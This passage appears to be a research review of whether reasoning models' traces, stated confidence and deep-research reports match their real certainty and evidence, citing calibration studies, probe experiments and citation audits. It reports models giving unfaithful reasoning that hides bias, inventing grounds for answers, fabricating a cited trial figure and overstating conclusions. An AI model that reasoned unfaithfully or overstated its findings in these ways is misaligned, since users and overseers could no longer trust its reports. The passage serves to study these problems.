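In *Can You Trust What I Think?*, Xu (2026) followed individual facts from the trace to the answer, whereas a monitor gives one verdict on a whole response. The study had DeepSeek's reasoning model and smaller models distilled from it (1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters) write biographies.

An LLM judge first discarded the sentences in the trace that planned the biography and kept those about the person. It then labeled each remaining sentence as speculation, low certainty or high certainty, based on its wording. A program split both the trace and the biography into atomic claims and checked them against Wikipedia. Finally, a judge looked for the sentences in the trace that supported each claim in the biography.

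Speculative and low-certainty facts appeared in the biography only slightly less often than high-certainty facts, so the models did little to filter out their guesses. In models with at least 8 billion parameters, facts that sounded more certain in the trace were also more often correct, but this was not true of smaller models.

These results are preliminary. The short paper doesn't give the inclusion rates, so readers can't tell how large the difference was, and it covers only one model family and one task. Its labels also describe only the wording of the trace. A model that wrote "maybe she studied in Ohio" in its trace and "she may have studied in Ohio" in the biography would have included a speculative fact without overstating it. To measure overstatement, Xu would also need to score the certainty of the biography's sentences.

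Models also checked their own facts better when they saw only the fact than when they saw the whole trace, which sometimes misled them. An LLM judge that uses a trace to estimate warranted confidence could be misled in the same way. But a small classifier trained to predict which facts were true worked best when it saw both the fact and the matching sentences from the trace, so the trace did contain useful information.

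A 2025 experiment with a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 also suggests that the trace holds much of the information needed for a well-hedged answer. Researchers gave R1's traces to a second model and asked it how confident the answer should be. Its estimates were about as reliable as R1's own stated confidence. If a second model can recover the confidence from the trace, a lack of information does not explain a firm answer that follows a doubtful trace.

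### Whether hesitation predicts mistakes

If the doubts in reasoning traces are real, answers that follow them should be wrong more often. *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains* (Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues, 2025) tested this with DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both now old. The models got about 70% right on thousands of mathematics problems from Omni-MATH and about 9% right on questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

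Answers were much less likely to be right when the trace contained certain words. On Omni-MATH, DeepSeek-R1 was right 72.5% of the time overall, but only about 30% of the time when its trace contained "guess". For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, accuracy fell from 69% to about 55% with the same word. "Stuck" and "hard" were also associated with lower accuracy. The researchers tested a rule that marked an answer wrong if its trace contained any of five warning words. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the rule scored 0.31 on Omni-MATH, while a rule based on the models' stated confidence scored 0.07. Both scores are low, and the researchers chose the words using results from the same benchmarks, which probably inflated their rule's score.

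Ordinary hedges were much less informative. The share of hedged sentences in a trace correlated only weakly with accuracy (−0.24 to −0.04, depending on the model and benchmark). One reason may be that the word list includes "would", "should" and "essentially", which often appear in mathematical arguments without expressing doubt. Models also hedge differently, so *SELFDOUBT* (2026) builds a separate list for each model from its traces.

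The warning words may also identify difficult subjects rather than doubtful reasoning. They include "four" and "positions", which express no doubt but may be common in geometry and counting problems, where the models did worse than in algebra. Hedging also rose with difficulty, from about 10% of sentences in a typical Omni-MATH trace to about 20% on Humanity's Last Exam. Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) found in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* that the length of a trace also signals uncertainty, about as well as stated confidence does, but in the tests by Vanhoyweghen and colleagues length had no predictive value on the harder benchmark.

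One way to separate doubt from difficulty is to compare several attempts at the same question. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) includes this comparison in a study of 15,282 responses from 15 open models with 3 billion to 9 billion parameters. The researchers compared reasoning models with similar models without reasoning training, and used GPT-4o to label whether each response expressed doubt. In the main tests, reasoning models expressed doubt in 25% to 85% of responses, depending on the benchmark, compared with 4% to 28% for the other models.

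Across all questions, text-only models were right 14 percentage points less often when they expressed doubt. The researchers then had two versions of Qwen3-4B attempt each of 250 mathematics problems eight times and compared attempts at the same problem. The reasoning version was right almost equally often with and without doubt (0.6 points more often with it), while the other version was right 9 points less often when it expressed doubt.

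For the reasoning version of this small model, then, doubt mostly reflected how hard the problem was rather than how good the particular attempt was. The doubt is still worth reporting, because the school board reads only one report and would want to know that the question was hard, even if a second, more confident-sounding attempt would have been no more reliable.

The near-zero difference may also come from two opposite effects cancelling out. A response that expresses doubt gets the same label whether the model resolved the doubt or gave up. In the same comparison, attempts in which the reasoning version corrected itself were right 27 points more often than attempts in which it didn't. A right answer may therefore be more likely when a doubt leads to a correction and less likely when it goes unresolved. Anyone comparing an answer with its trace has to distinguish these two cases.

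Nyandwi and colleagues report a far stronger relation for what they call confidence calibration, which here means that a response's certainty matches the strength of its reasoning. Text-only models were right 99.6% of the time when GPT-4o labeled the two as matching and 20.0% of the time when it didn't. These figures are hard to trust because GPT-4o was given the correct answer. With that answer available, a judge will more readily label a wrong response's reasoning as weak and its confidence as excessive. Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't remove this bias. A judge measuring overstatement should not be given the correct answer, since an unsupported conclusion can still be true.

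Hedges are also a weak sign of error in final answers. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 24.7% of wrong answers contained a hedge, compared with 11.1% of correct ones. Using the presence of a hedge to tell wrong answers from correct ones scored 0.56, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the questions lacked a detail needed to answer them, so a model had to assume it to answer. Only 27 of 471 answers to these questions stated the assumption or noted that something was missing. A model can therefore overstate its conclusion by leaving an assumption unstated, even if the answer would be correct under that assumption.

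### Hesitation after the answer is settled

A particular "wait" doesn't necessarily mean that the model is unsure at that moment, even if hesitation is more common on hard questions. *Reasoning Theater*, from the AI research company Goodfire, describes a test on two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, and some smaller ones. The researchers trained probes, small programs that predict the final answer from the numbers inside the network, and compared them with a monitor that read only the trace.

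On multiple-choice questions that mostly required recall, the best probes predicted the model's final answer correctly about 88% of the time, averaged over all points in the trace. They could often predict it near the start, when the monitor could not yet do so from the text. On one history question, the probe predicted the answer with high confidence before the model had finished reading the prompt, yet the model wrote that it needed to "recall the term" and went through the options several times. On harder science questions, the probes and the monitor became more accurate together, so the trace seemed to follow the model's progress more closely.

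DeepSeek-R1 kept reasoning after its answer was clear. Stopping it as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95% saved 68% of the tokens on the easier questions and 33% on the harder ones. Accuracy stayed at 97% of its original level on the easier questions and did not fall on the harder ones.

Moments such as "Wait" and "Aha" were twice as common in responses where the probe had low confidence, so they reflected uncertainty about the response as a whole. But they did not reliably occur when the probe's prediction changed. Similarly, *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found that sentences opening with words such as "wait", "but" and "check" were about as common after the model had settled on its answer as before, across three models.

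Some of this hesitation may be a style that models learn from examples. Nyandwi and colleagues also tested two versions of the open model OLMo-3 that had been trained on worked examples but not yet with reinforcement learning. The version trained to reason expressed doubt in 33.1% of its responses, compared with 1.0% for the ordinary version. But models do not seem to adjust their traces easily on request. OpenAI instructed GPT-5.4 Thinking to control its trace, for example by avoiding certain words, and the model succeeded in only 0.3% of 10,000-character traces. The hesitation is therefore more likely to be a habit than a display for the reader.

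Suppose a model already has the answer to an easy question but writes "Wait, maybe it's B" before answering "A" without a hedge. A judge that used the trace's average certainty as the benchmark would count an overstatement, although the model was never unsure. Counting such cases would exaggerate how often models overstate, mostly on easy questions. One safeguard is to ask the question again several times, as in the test of the hedge about Obama's birth year. If the answer never changes, the hesitation probably reflected little uncertainty.

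### Confident traces with weak reasoning

The opposite error occurs when a trace sounds more certain than its reasoning justifies. An answer that matches its certainty would pass the comparison but still be overstated.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for traces that misrepresent how a model reached its answer. They wrote 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat is south of the river. A consistent model should answer yes to one and no to the other.

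Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts, and it answered no to the second in 126 of 200. In the printed example for the first question, it reasoned from the hemispheres the places are in. For the second, it argued that places on different continents are not south of each other in any meaningful sense. Either argument might look acceptable alone, and the model did not mention in either trace that the order of the names affected its answer.

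The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two questions and the error fitted a general bias toward yes or no on questions of that type. The rate was 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget. These are older models, and newer ones might have different rates. In a typical model, 18% of unfaithful pairs used the same facts for both questions but switched the argument. The order of the names might affect which facts a model recalls, which could explain other unfaithful pairs but not these.

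More reasoning sometimes replaced an honest refusal with an unsupported answer. With a budget of 1,024 tokens, Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to choose yes or no in at least one of ten attempts on 27.1% of the questions, often because it lacked information. With 64,000 tokens, this fell to 6.5%. Some of the extra answers may have been justified, but the researchers read the responses and found questions on which the model had reasoned for longer and then made up grounds for a yes or a no. Comparing the answer with the longer trace would miss this, because the trace contains the invented grounds.

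Arcuschin and colleagues also examined correct answers to problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for university students. One problem asked for which positive whole numbers *n* the equation 2*aⁿ* + 3*bⁿ* = 4*cⁿ* has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, tried one set of numbers for *n* = 2, which failed. It then wrote that "after careful examination of the constraints" there was no solution for any *n* of 2 or more. The conclusion is correct, but one failed attempt does not prove it. In a separate conversation, the same model judged the step obviously invalid.

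Here the overstatement is inside the reasoning. The final answer is correct and no firmer than the sentence before it, so checking its accuracy or comparing the wording would not reveal a fault. A judge would have to check whether each step follows from the last. Reasoning models took such shortcuts less often than ordinary ones in all three pairs tested, but they still took some.

Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces are more useful for discounting answers than for certifying them. This also applies to checking for overstatement. A reader has good reason to be less confident in a firm answer when the trace ends with an unresolved doubt, but an answer may be stronger than the reasoning supports even when the trace contains no doubt.

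To measure how often reports leave out doubts that the reasoning never resolved, researchers would start with real requests for reports and have people mark each doubt still open at the end of the reasoning trace. They would then check whether the report expresses that doubt, in any words, and ask the model the same question again to see whether its answer varies. Dividing the number of omitted doubts by the number of open ones would give the omission rate, which OpenAI's monitors could not measure.

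## Wording compared with the model's internal confidence

Hesitant wording in a reasoning trace can be a habit, so it doesn't reliably show how sure a model is. Researchers therefore also estimate the model's internal confidence and compare it with how decisive the text is. This tests faithful calibration, which is whether the wording matches the model's confidence. A firm conclusion can pass this test if the model is confident, even when the evidence in the report is weak.

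### Three ways to estimate internal confidence

The simplest way to estimate a model's internal confidence is to ask it the same question many times. Suppose a model answers that a school trial began in 2019, and a researcher collects 20 more answers. Thirteen agree, three give a different year, and four give no year. Yona and colleagues count only contradictions, which gives a confidence of 1 − 3/20, or 0.85. Liu and colleagues also count an answer that neither agrees nor contradicts as half a contradiction, which gives 1 − (3 + 2)/20, or 0.75. If the original answer scores 0.95 for decisiveness, it is too firm by 0.10 under the first rule and by 0.20 under the second.

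Sampling works on any model, including closed ones, but it measures only how often the model repeats an answer. A model that learned a false date in training may repeat it in all 20 answers and get a confidence of 1.

The second method uses token probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so in a multiple-choice test the probability of the chosen option can serve as the confidence. But in running text, no single token represents the claim. Gani and colleagues use a method called DeepConf, which takes the five most likely candidates for each token. If one candidate is much more likely than the rest, the other four have tiny probabilities, and the average negative logarithm of the five is large. They divide this average by 8, cap the result at 1, and then average the capped values over the tokens in a step.

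The resulting score is not a probability. If the leading candidate has 96% and the other four have 1% each, the score is only 0.46, while an even five-way split gets 0.20. Gani and colleagues chose the number 8 to fit the range they saw in early tests, so the gap between this score and decisiveness depends partly on that choice. Token probabilities also reflect uncertainty about phrasing. A model may put nearly all its probability on saying that later starts help, but split it between "raise" and "improve".

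The third method uses hidden states. Recurrent Confidence Chain (RCC) links the tokens in each step of a trace to the step before through these states, and averages the token probabilities across those links. It then updates its running confidence by adding 40% of the new value to 60% of the previous estimate. If the running confidence is 0.5 and the next three steps each score 0.9, the estimate rises to 0.66, 0.76 and 0.81. An early doubt therefore lowers the estimate for several steps, even if the model has already resolved it. Other researchers train probes on the hidden states, as in the Goodfire experiments.

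### Decisive answers at every level of confidence

In 2024, Yona and colleagues tested three Gemini models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on short factual questions. When the prompt didn't mention uncertainty, none of the models hedged. Yet on PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure people and works, the highest average confidence was about 0.8.

The models' scores on cMFG, which averages faithfulness over the levels of confidence, were between 0.52 and 0.57, barely above the 0.5 a model would get by always sounding certain. Asking the models to hedge when uncertain raised the best score to 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on PopQA, but the same model got only 0.59 on real users' search questions. Even 0.70 is below the 0.71 expected from adding "probably" to every answer, so it doesn't show that the hedges were in the right places.

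Liu and colleagues ran a much broader test in 2025, with 16 models and ten data sets. They used a plain prompt and four differently worded requests to express uncertainty. With the plain prompt, the models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, and many answers were almost fully decisive even when the model's confidence was very low. With the best prompt for each data set, the averages rose to between 0.50 and 0.62. Choosing the best prompt after seeing the results raises the scores, but they stayed below 0.71 even so. Larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones from the same family.

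The lowest scores may partly reflect how poorly cMFG handles parts of the confidence scale that a model never uses. But Liu and colleagues also checked, without using cMFG, whether a model's average decisiveness rose with its average confidence across data sets and prompts. The correlation was statistically significant for only two of the 16 models. Averages can hide what happens in individual answers, but the relation was also weak when Yona and colleagues plotted individual answers for two of their best-scoring combinations of model and prompt.

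Both studies tested only models that are now old. They establish that decisive wording was a poor guide to those models' internal confidence, but current models may differ.

### The wording of reasoning traces

Gani and colleagues extended the test to reasoning models in 2026. They tested seven open models on five data sets covering competition mathematics, graduate-level science, expert questions from many fields, legal reasoning and puzzles about short stories.

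Gani and colleagues use a method they call prefix-conditioned sampling. For up to 20 steps in each trace, they keep the question and all earlier steps fixed, have the model continue from that point ten times, and count the continuations that fit the original step. Ordinary sampling doesn't work well on long traces because each new trace takes different steps, so a researcher can't match steps across traces.

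This measures how confident the model is in a step given everything it has already written. Suppose a model starting from scratch concludes half the time that later school starts help and half the time that they don't. Once a trace contains a long argument that they help, all ten continuations may agree. The last step then gets a confidence of 1, whereas sampling complete answers would give 0.5, which is more useful to a reader who sees only the conclusion.

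The main results cover DeepSeek-R1-8B, a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and QwQ-32B, a larger model trained with reinforcement learning. The table shows averages over the five data sets. Its last three rows use cMFG\*, the variant that covers only the range of confidence a model uses.

| Measure | DeepSeek-R1-8B | QwQ-32B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decisiveness of the trace | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Confidence from token probabilities | 0.77 | 0.69 |
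| Confidence from hidden states | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Confidence from sampling | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| cMFG\* with token probabilities | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| cMFG\* with hidden states | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| cMFG\* with sampling | 0.66 | 0.67 |

Gani and colleagues call this moderate faithfulness. The scores can't be compared with the lower ones in the earlier studies, because a model can get a high cMFG\* with wording that never changes. Rank correlations are more informative. From step to step, decisiveness correlated at 0.45 with confidence from token probabilities, 0.21 with confidence from hidden states and 0.16 with confidence from sampling. Even the highest correlation may overstate the models' faithfulness, since token probabilities depend on the local wording as well as on the claim.

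Whether these traces tend to understate the model's confidence also depends on how that confidence is estimated. With hidden states, understatement was far more common than overstatement. With token probabilities, the wording understated the model's confidence in 54% of cases and overstated it in 31%. With sampling, the figures were 46% and 45%.

A legal example shows the disagreement on a single trace. QwQ-32B had to decide whether a sentence overruled an earlier court decision. The model called the matter "speculative" in its trace, which had an average decisiveness of 0.57. The estimates of its internal confidence were 0.68 from token probabilities, 0.73 from hidden states and 0.88 from sampling, so the trace was too cautious by all three.

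But the model then answered "No". That answer was correct, and a judge who saw it alone would probably score its decisiveness near 1, well above all three estimates. So a model's reasoning trace can understate its confidence while its final answer overstates it. Gani and colleagues' results can't show how often this happens, because they scored the traces of reasoning models and not their final answers.

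Short, wrong reasoning can also get a high sampling confidence. In one story puzzle, someone moves a logbook while a character named Charles is elsewhere, and the model must say where Charles would look for it. QwQ-32B took three steps to choose the logbook's new location, which was wrong, and got a sampling confidence of 1. DeepSeek-R1-8B took 147 steps to reach the right answer and got 0.54. The long trace had many points where the model could have reasoned differently, so its steps were less repeatable.

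To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Gani and colleagues compared two ordinary models with versions fine-tuned on reasoning traces. The table shows results on graduate-level science questions, with confidence estimated from hidden states.

| Model | Decisiveness | Internal confidence | cMFG\* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with reasoning training | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
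| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5 7B with reasoning training | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.64 |

Reasoning training made the wording much more hesitant, while internal confidence rose slightly. Gani and colleagues correctly describe this as a loss of faithfulness, but the models moved toward understatement. The comparison is also uneven because it sets one model's working notes against another's finished explanation. Comparing both models' final answers would be more relevant to overstatement.

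### Confidence that models state on request

Researchers can also ask a model how confident it is. The reply, called verbalized confidence, is part of the output and may differ from internal confidence. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared the methods on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. Token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement among samples, confidence expressed in words, and finally confidence stated as a number.

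Reasoning might improve a model's stated confidence, since exploring alternatives gives it more to base an estimate on. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning models built on the same four base models, all with about 32 billion parameters. After answering a question, each model chose one of ten confidence bands, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons.

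On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, the ordinary Qwen2.5 model had a calibration error of 0.129, meaning its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 13 percentage points on average. A reasoning version distilled from DeepSeek-R1 was about equally accurate but had an error of 0.042. The ordinary model chose one of the top two confidence bands for more than 80% of the questions. The reasoning version spread its answers across the bands more widely but still rarely gave a confidence below 55%.

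The count of 33 may need a correction. In the main tables, QwQ and the thinking mode of Qwen3 have identical results to three decimal places on every data set, which is very unlikely for two different models. One set of results is probably a copying error, and without it the count would be 27 of 30, which would not change the conclusion.

Yoon and colleagues also edited the distilled model's traces and asked for its confidence again. Cutting the alternatives and changes of mind raised the calibration error on TriviaQA from 0.042 to 0.161. Removing only phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" raised it to 0.109, because the model became overconfident. If a report-writing system drops hedges from its notes at one stage, the model writing the next stage may likewise become more confident.

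Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached a less favorable conclusion in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and a Gemini reasoning model, and found that stated confidence was often above 85% even for wrong answers. They then tested Claude and o3-mini with low, medium and high amounts of reasoning. On difficult science questions, increasing reasoning from low to high raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points and reduced the calibration error by 5.5. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, accuracy barely improved and the calibration error grew.

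On questions that the models got wrong at every level of reasoning, the calibration error rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so the calibration error equals the average stated confidence, and the rise means that o3-mini became 7 points more confident in its wrong answers. That is a fault, but wrong answers alone give an incomplete picture, because the same rise in confidence would be an improvement on questions the model always gets right.

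### Why the results on reasoning differ

Both studies can be right because they make different comparisons. Yoon and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary ones, while Mei and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning without using ordinary models as a control.

Suppose an ordinary model's stated confidence is 95% and its accuracy is 60%, a gap of 35 points. A reasoning model's stated confidence is 85% and its accuracy is 65%, a gap of 20 points. With more reasoning, its confidence rises to 90% and its accuracy to 66%, a gap of 24 points. In this example, reasoning narrows the gap and further reasoning widens it again, but confidence exceeds accuracy in all three cases. Consistent with this, Yoon and colleagues found that extending models' reasoning by adding "Wait" to the end of the trace did not reliably improve calibration further.

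The type of question also matters. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tested the same two models that had performed so differently on TriviaQA, the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B and the reasoning version distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The table combines the two studies, starting with the questions that the reasoning version answered most accurately. NonambigQA and FreshQA, like TriviaQA, are sets of factual questions.

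| Questions | Study | Accuracy with reasoning | Calibration error, ordinary | Calibration error, reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | Yoon and colleagues | 73% | 0.129 | 0.042 |
| Competition mathematics | Zeng and colleagues | 66% | 0.752 | 0.240 |
| NonambigQA | Yoon and colleagues | 49% | 0.297 | 0.195 |
| FreshQA | Zeng and colleagues | 36% | 0.438 | 0.483 |
| SimpleQA | Zeng and colleagues | 7% | 0.623 | 0.702 |

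The reasoning version was better calibrated on the first three sets and worse on the two hardest. A model can notice an error while working through a mathematics problem, but it can't work out an obscure date it never learned. More reasoning about the date may only produce more arguments for a guess.

The last two rows aren't directly comparable, because Zeng and colleagues left out questions that a model declined to answer. The ordinary model declined 2,492 questions across the two sets, and the reasoning version declined only 76. The reasoning version was therefore scored on questions that the ordinary model had declined, which could explain its larger error. But a user would receive many more confident wrong answers from it. The problem may be limited to smaller models, since the full DeepSeek-R1 was better calibrated on SimpleQA than the ordinary DeepSeek-V3, with an error of 0.324 against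 0.515.

Later work fits this explanation. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that stated confidence tracked correctness more closely in reasoning models, but that overconfidence grew as tasks became harder. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) used prompts to control how much models reasoned and reports that more reasoning made them overconfident. The timing of the confidence assessment can also matter. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence before reasoning, about whether the model can solve the question, from confidence afterwards, about whether a particular answer is right.

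The mathematics result is probably less relevant to a school board than the results on factual questions. A report on school hours depends on facts about particular trials. If the model doesn't have those facts, a longer reasoning trace may make it more confident without making it more accurate.

### Whether confidence affects what a model does

Comparing a model's wording with its internal confidence has little point unless that confidence affects its behavior. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether it does by changing the confidence directly. They gave the open model Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain. Their "confidence" direction was the difference between the model's hidden states when it strongly preferred an answer to abstaining and its hidden states when that preference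 was weak.

Shifting the hidden states along this direction while the model answered new questions changed how often it abstained. It abstained 28.2% of the time with no shift, 66.5% with the strongest shift toward low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest shift toward high confidence. Since the questions stayed the same, the shift must have caused the change.

However, part of this effect is built into the design. The researchers defined the direction by how strongly the model preferred answering to abstaining, so moving along it should change how often the model abstains. Another of their experiments avoids this problem because they first measured GPT-4o's confidence when abstaining was not an option. This measurement predicted its later abstentions much better than question difficulty did. GPT-4o was about equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was 77%.

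Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, investigated what stated confidence measures. Models answered a question and rated their confidence. Later they saw their answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know". Stated confidence was only loosely related to token probabilities, with a correlation of 0.3 to 0.4, and it predicted whether models would abstain even after the researchers accounted for those probabilities.

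In models without reasoning, the ratings predicted this decision better than they predicted whether the answer was right. The two scores typically differed by 0.13, where a score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For token probabilities, the typical difference was 0.02. In four reasoning models, stated confidence also followed the decision more closely than it followed correctness. A high rating may therefore be better evidence that the model is ready to commit to an answer than that the answer is right.

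Together with the earlier findings, this suggests that models have internal signals of confidence that affect whether they answer, but that their wording has often not matched those signals. However, neither study tested wording, and choosing whether to answer is different from choosing between "improve" and "may improve".

### From short answers to a report's conclusion

Most of these experiments use short answers or single steps of a trace, and researchers have no agreed way to estimate a model's internal confidence in the conclusion of a report several pages long. Token probabilities would reflect choices of phrasing as well as doubt about the conclusion, and the preceding pages may make the conclusion's main words highly predictable. Methods based on hidden states would need validation on whole reports.

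Sampling is easier to adapt, but the researcher has to decide what counts as agreement. Suppose one report concludes that "later starts improve attendance, alertness and results", and 20 new reports conclude that "later starts may help a little". None of the 20 contradicts the first, so Yona and colleagues' rule would give the stronger conclusion a confidence of 1. A judge would have to compare the strength and scope of the conclusions as well as their direction.

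The researcher also has to decide what to keep fixed across reports. If the system runs a new search for each one, the conclusions may differ because the documents differ. If the model rewrites only the last paragraph, nearly every version may agree because the body largely determines the conclusion. A reasonable compromise would be to fix the documents and have the model write everything else again. If 19 of 20 such reports called a benefit "possible" and one called it "certain", that one would differ from the model's usual reading of the same evidence, and a researcher could find it without estimating a probability.

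## Audits of long research reports

Deep research systems cite many documents, so auditors can check whether each sentence agrees with its sources. Several audits have found that a large share of sentences don't. These audits provide less evidence about whether a report's conclusions are too strong, because a report can cite every finding correctly and still conclude more than the findings support.

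### Claims checked by specialists

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) had PhD students check reports on their own specialties, in five fields from control theory to public health. Each student wrote six research questions, which went to OpenAI's and Google's deep research products and to an open system built on a Qwen model. The student then chose one report from each system, for 15 reports in all.

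One report can contain hundreds of claims, and a difficult claim can take hours to check, so the researchers sampled about 40 per report. They first rated each claim's importance from 1 to 5. In their example quotas, 40% of the sample comes from claims essential to the report's thesis, 35% from claims that directly support the essential ones, and none from irrelevant claims. Within each importance level, they favored claims that an automatic checker had flagged as doubtful.

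The students judged each sentence against the wider literature, not just the page it cited, and labeled it supported, inconclusive or contradictory. If any part of a sentence failed, the whole sentence failed. The researchers had deliberately put errors into 120 of the 621 sentences in the test set. Of the other 501, 27.0% (about 135) were inconclusive or contradictory, both of which Huang and colleagues call unsupported.

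The sampling favored suspicious claims, so that figure is not the error rate for a whole report. But it also favored central claims, which often appear in the conclusion.

The labels were hard to get right. On hidden test sentences with known answers, the students working alone were right 60.8% of the time. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% after they reviewed the verdicts and reasons of three increasingly capable AI checkers. The 27.0% is based on these final labels. Most of the hidden sentences were false, so the 90.9% mainly measures how well the students caught errors and is weaker evidence about how often they rejected a sound claim.

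### Broad claims and invented ones

Huang and colleagues sort errors by whether they arise in collecting evidence, analyzing it or generalizing from it. Generalization errors include overstatements such as extending a finding beyond the group studied, dropping a condition, turning a limited result into an absolute one, and treating one small study as proof. Fabricated and misattributed sources count as collection errors.

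A report on injections that prevent HIV contained a collection error. It cited a press release for the claim that 75% of US participants in the 2024 PILLAR trial preferred the injections to daily pills. The press release mentioned neither the trial nor the figure, and the trial was not due to finish until December 2025. A report on scheduling construction projects instead overstated its claim. It called reinforcement learning "the most promising approach" for unpredictable conditions, while recent reviews described it as promising but had little evidence that it beat the alternatives.

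One way to tell the two kinds of error apart is to check whether weaker wording would fix the sentence. "A promising approach" would have been fine, but "the PILLAR trial may have found" would still have been wrong.

The table applies the same distinction to the school example. The last column shows whether someone who read only the report could find the error.

| Error | Stage | School example | Detectable from the report alone |
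| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented source | Collection | The report cites a Finnish trial that never took place. | No |
| Finding credited to the wrong source | Collection | The report credits the Danish result to a Norwegian paper. | No |
| Correlation presented as a cause | Analysis | Schools that start later have better scores, so later starts raise scores. | Yes, if the body describes a correlation |
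| Condition dropped | Generalization | The conclusion leaves out that the schools had volunteered. | Yes, if the body mentions it |
| Scope extended | Generalization | A result for pupils aged 15 to 17 becomes one for all pupils. | Yes, if the body gives the ages |

The students had to choose an error category for every sentence they marked as unsupported, but Huang and colleagues don't report how many sentences fell into each category. The 27.0% therefore can't be read as a rate of overstatement. Even a count of generalization errors would leave out some overstatements, because claiming a cause from a correlation is classed as an analysis error.

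### Partial support from cited pages

A simpler audit checks each cited claim against the page it cites. For *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025) collected 100 reports from each of four commercial systems in August and early September 2025. They used GPT-4o to rate whether the cited page supported each claim fully, partially or not at all. The paper gives the share of claims with full support and an average score, from which readers can calculate the shares with partial support and no support.

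| System | Full support | Partial support | No support | Cited claims per report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 71% | 7% | 22% | 109 |
| Qwen | 69% | 17% | 14% | 117 |
| Perplexity | 56% | 30% | 14% | 25 |
| Gemini | 55% | 36% | 9% | 78 |

(A claim with two sources counts twice in the last column.)

An overstated claim would naturally be rated as partially supported, since the page would support a weaker version of it. By that measure, Gemini's reports could have the most overstatement and OpenAI's the least, although OpenAI's also had the most claims with no support. But the partial category also includes claims whose pages were ambiguous. The judge could also give full support when a page was "highly relevant" to the claim, so some overstated claims were probably rated as fully supported. Several of the authors work at Alibaba, which makes Qwen, and they tuned the judge's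 prompts on Qwen reports.

### One-sided and overconfident answers

In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured confidence as well as support. They put 303 questions to nine public search and research systems in August 2025. Of the questions, 168 were leading ones on debated topics, such as why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels. GPT-5 split each answer into statements, marked which ones agreed or disagreed with the view the question implied, and scored the answer's confidence from 1 to 5.

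An answer was one-sided if it did not contain statements on both sides. A one-sided answer was overconfident if it also scored 5 for confidence. The last column covers all 303 questions and gives the share of relevant statements that none of the listed sources supported.

| Deep research system | One-sided | Overconfident | Unsupported statements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 15.2% | 12.5% |
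| YouChat | 63.1% | 19.6% | 74.6% |
| Perplexity | 63.1% | 5.6% | 97.5% |
| Gemini | 80.1% | 11.2% | 53.6% |
| Copilot | 94.8% | 0.0% | 90.2% |

Perplexity's 97.5% unsupported rate and the 56% full support that Fan and colleagues found at about the same time differ largely because the two audits counted different things. Perplexity gave only about one citation for every five statements, and Fan and colleagues checked only claims with citations. Where Perplexity did cite a source, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found the citation accurate 58.0% of the time, close to the 56% from Fan and colleagues. The unsupported rates are also rough, because the judge's verdicts on support correlated with human ones at only 0.62 and about 15% of the source pages could not be retrieved.

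The overconfidence rates are lower than those for ordinary AI search. Perplexity's search mode was very confident in over 90% of its answers to debate questions and one-sided in over 83%. But only one-sided answers can count as overconfident, so the definition excludes answers that, like the school report, discuss both sides at length and then end with unjustified certainty. It also counts confident, one-sided answers as overconfident even when all the good evidence is on one side.

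### Keeping the conditions on a claim

Checking a claim against its source reveals overstatement only if the checker tracks the conditions attached to each. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) included this check in an evaluation of 360 reports, written by nine systems answering the same 40 questions. The systems were newer than those in the earlier audits and included ChatGPT with GPT-6 and Claude with Opus 5.

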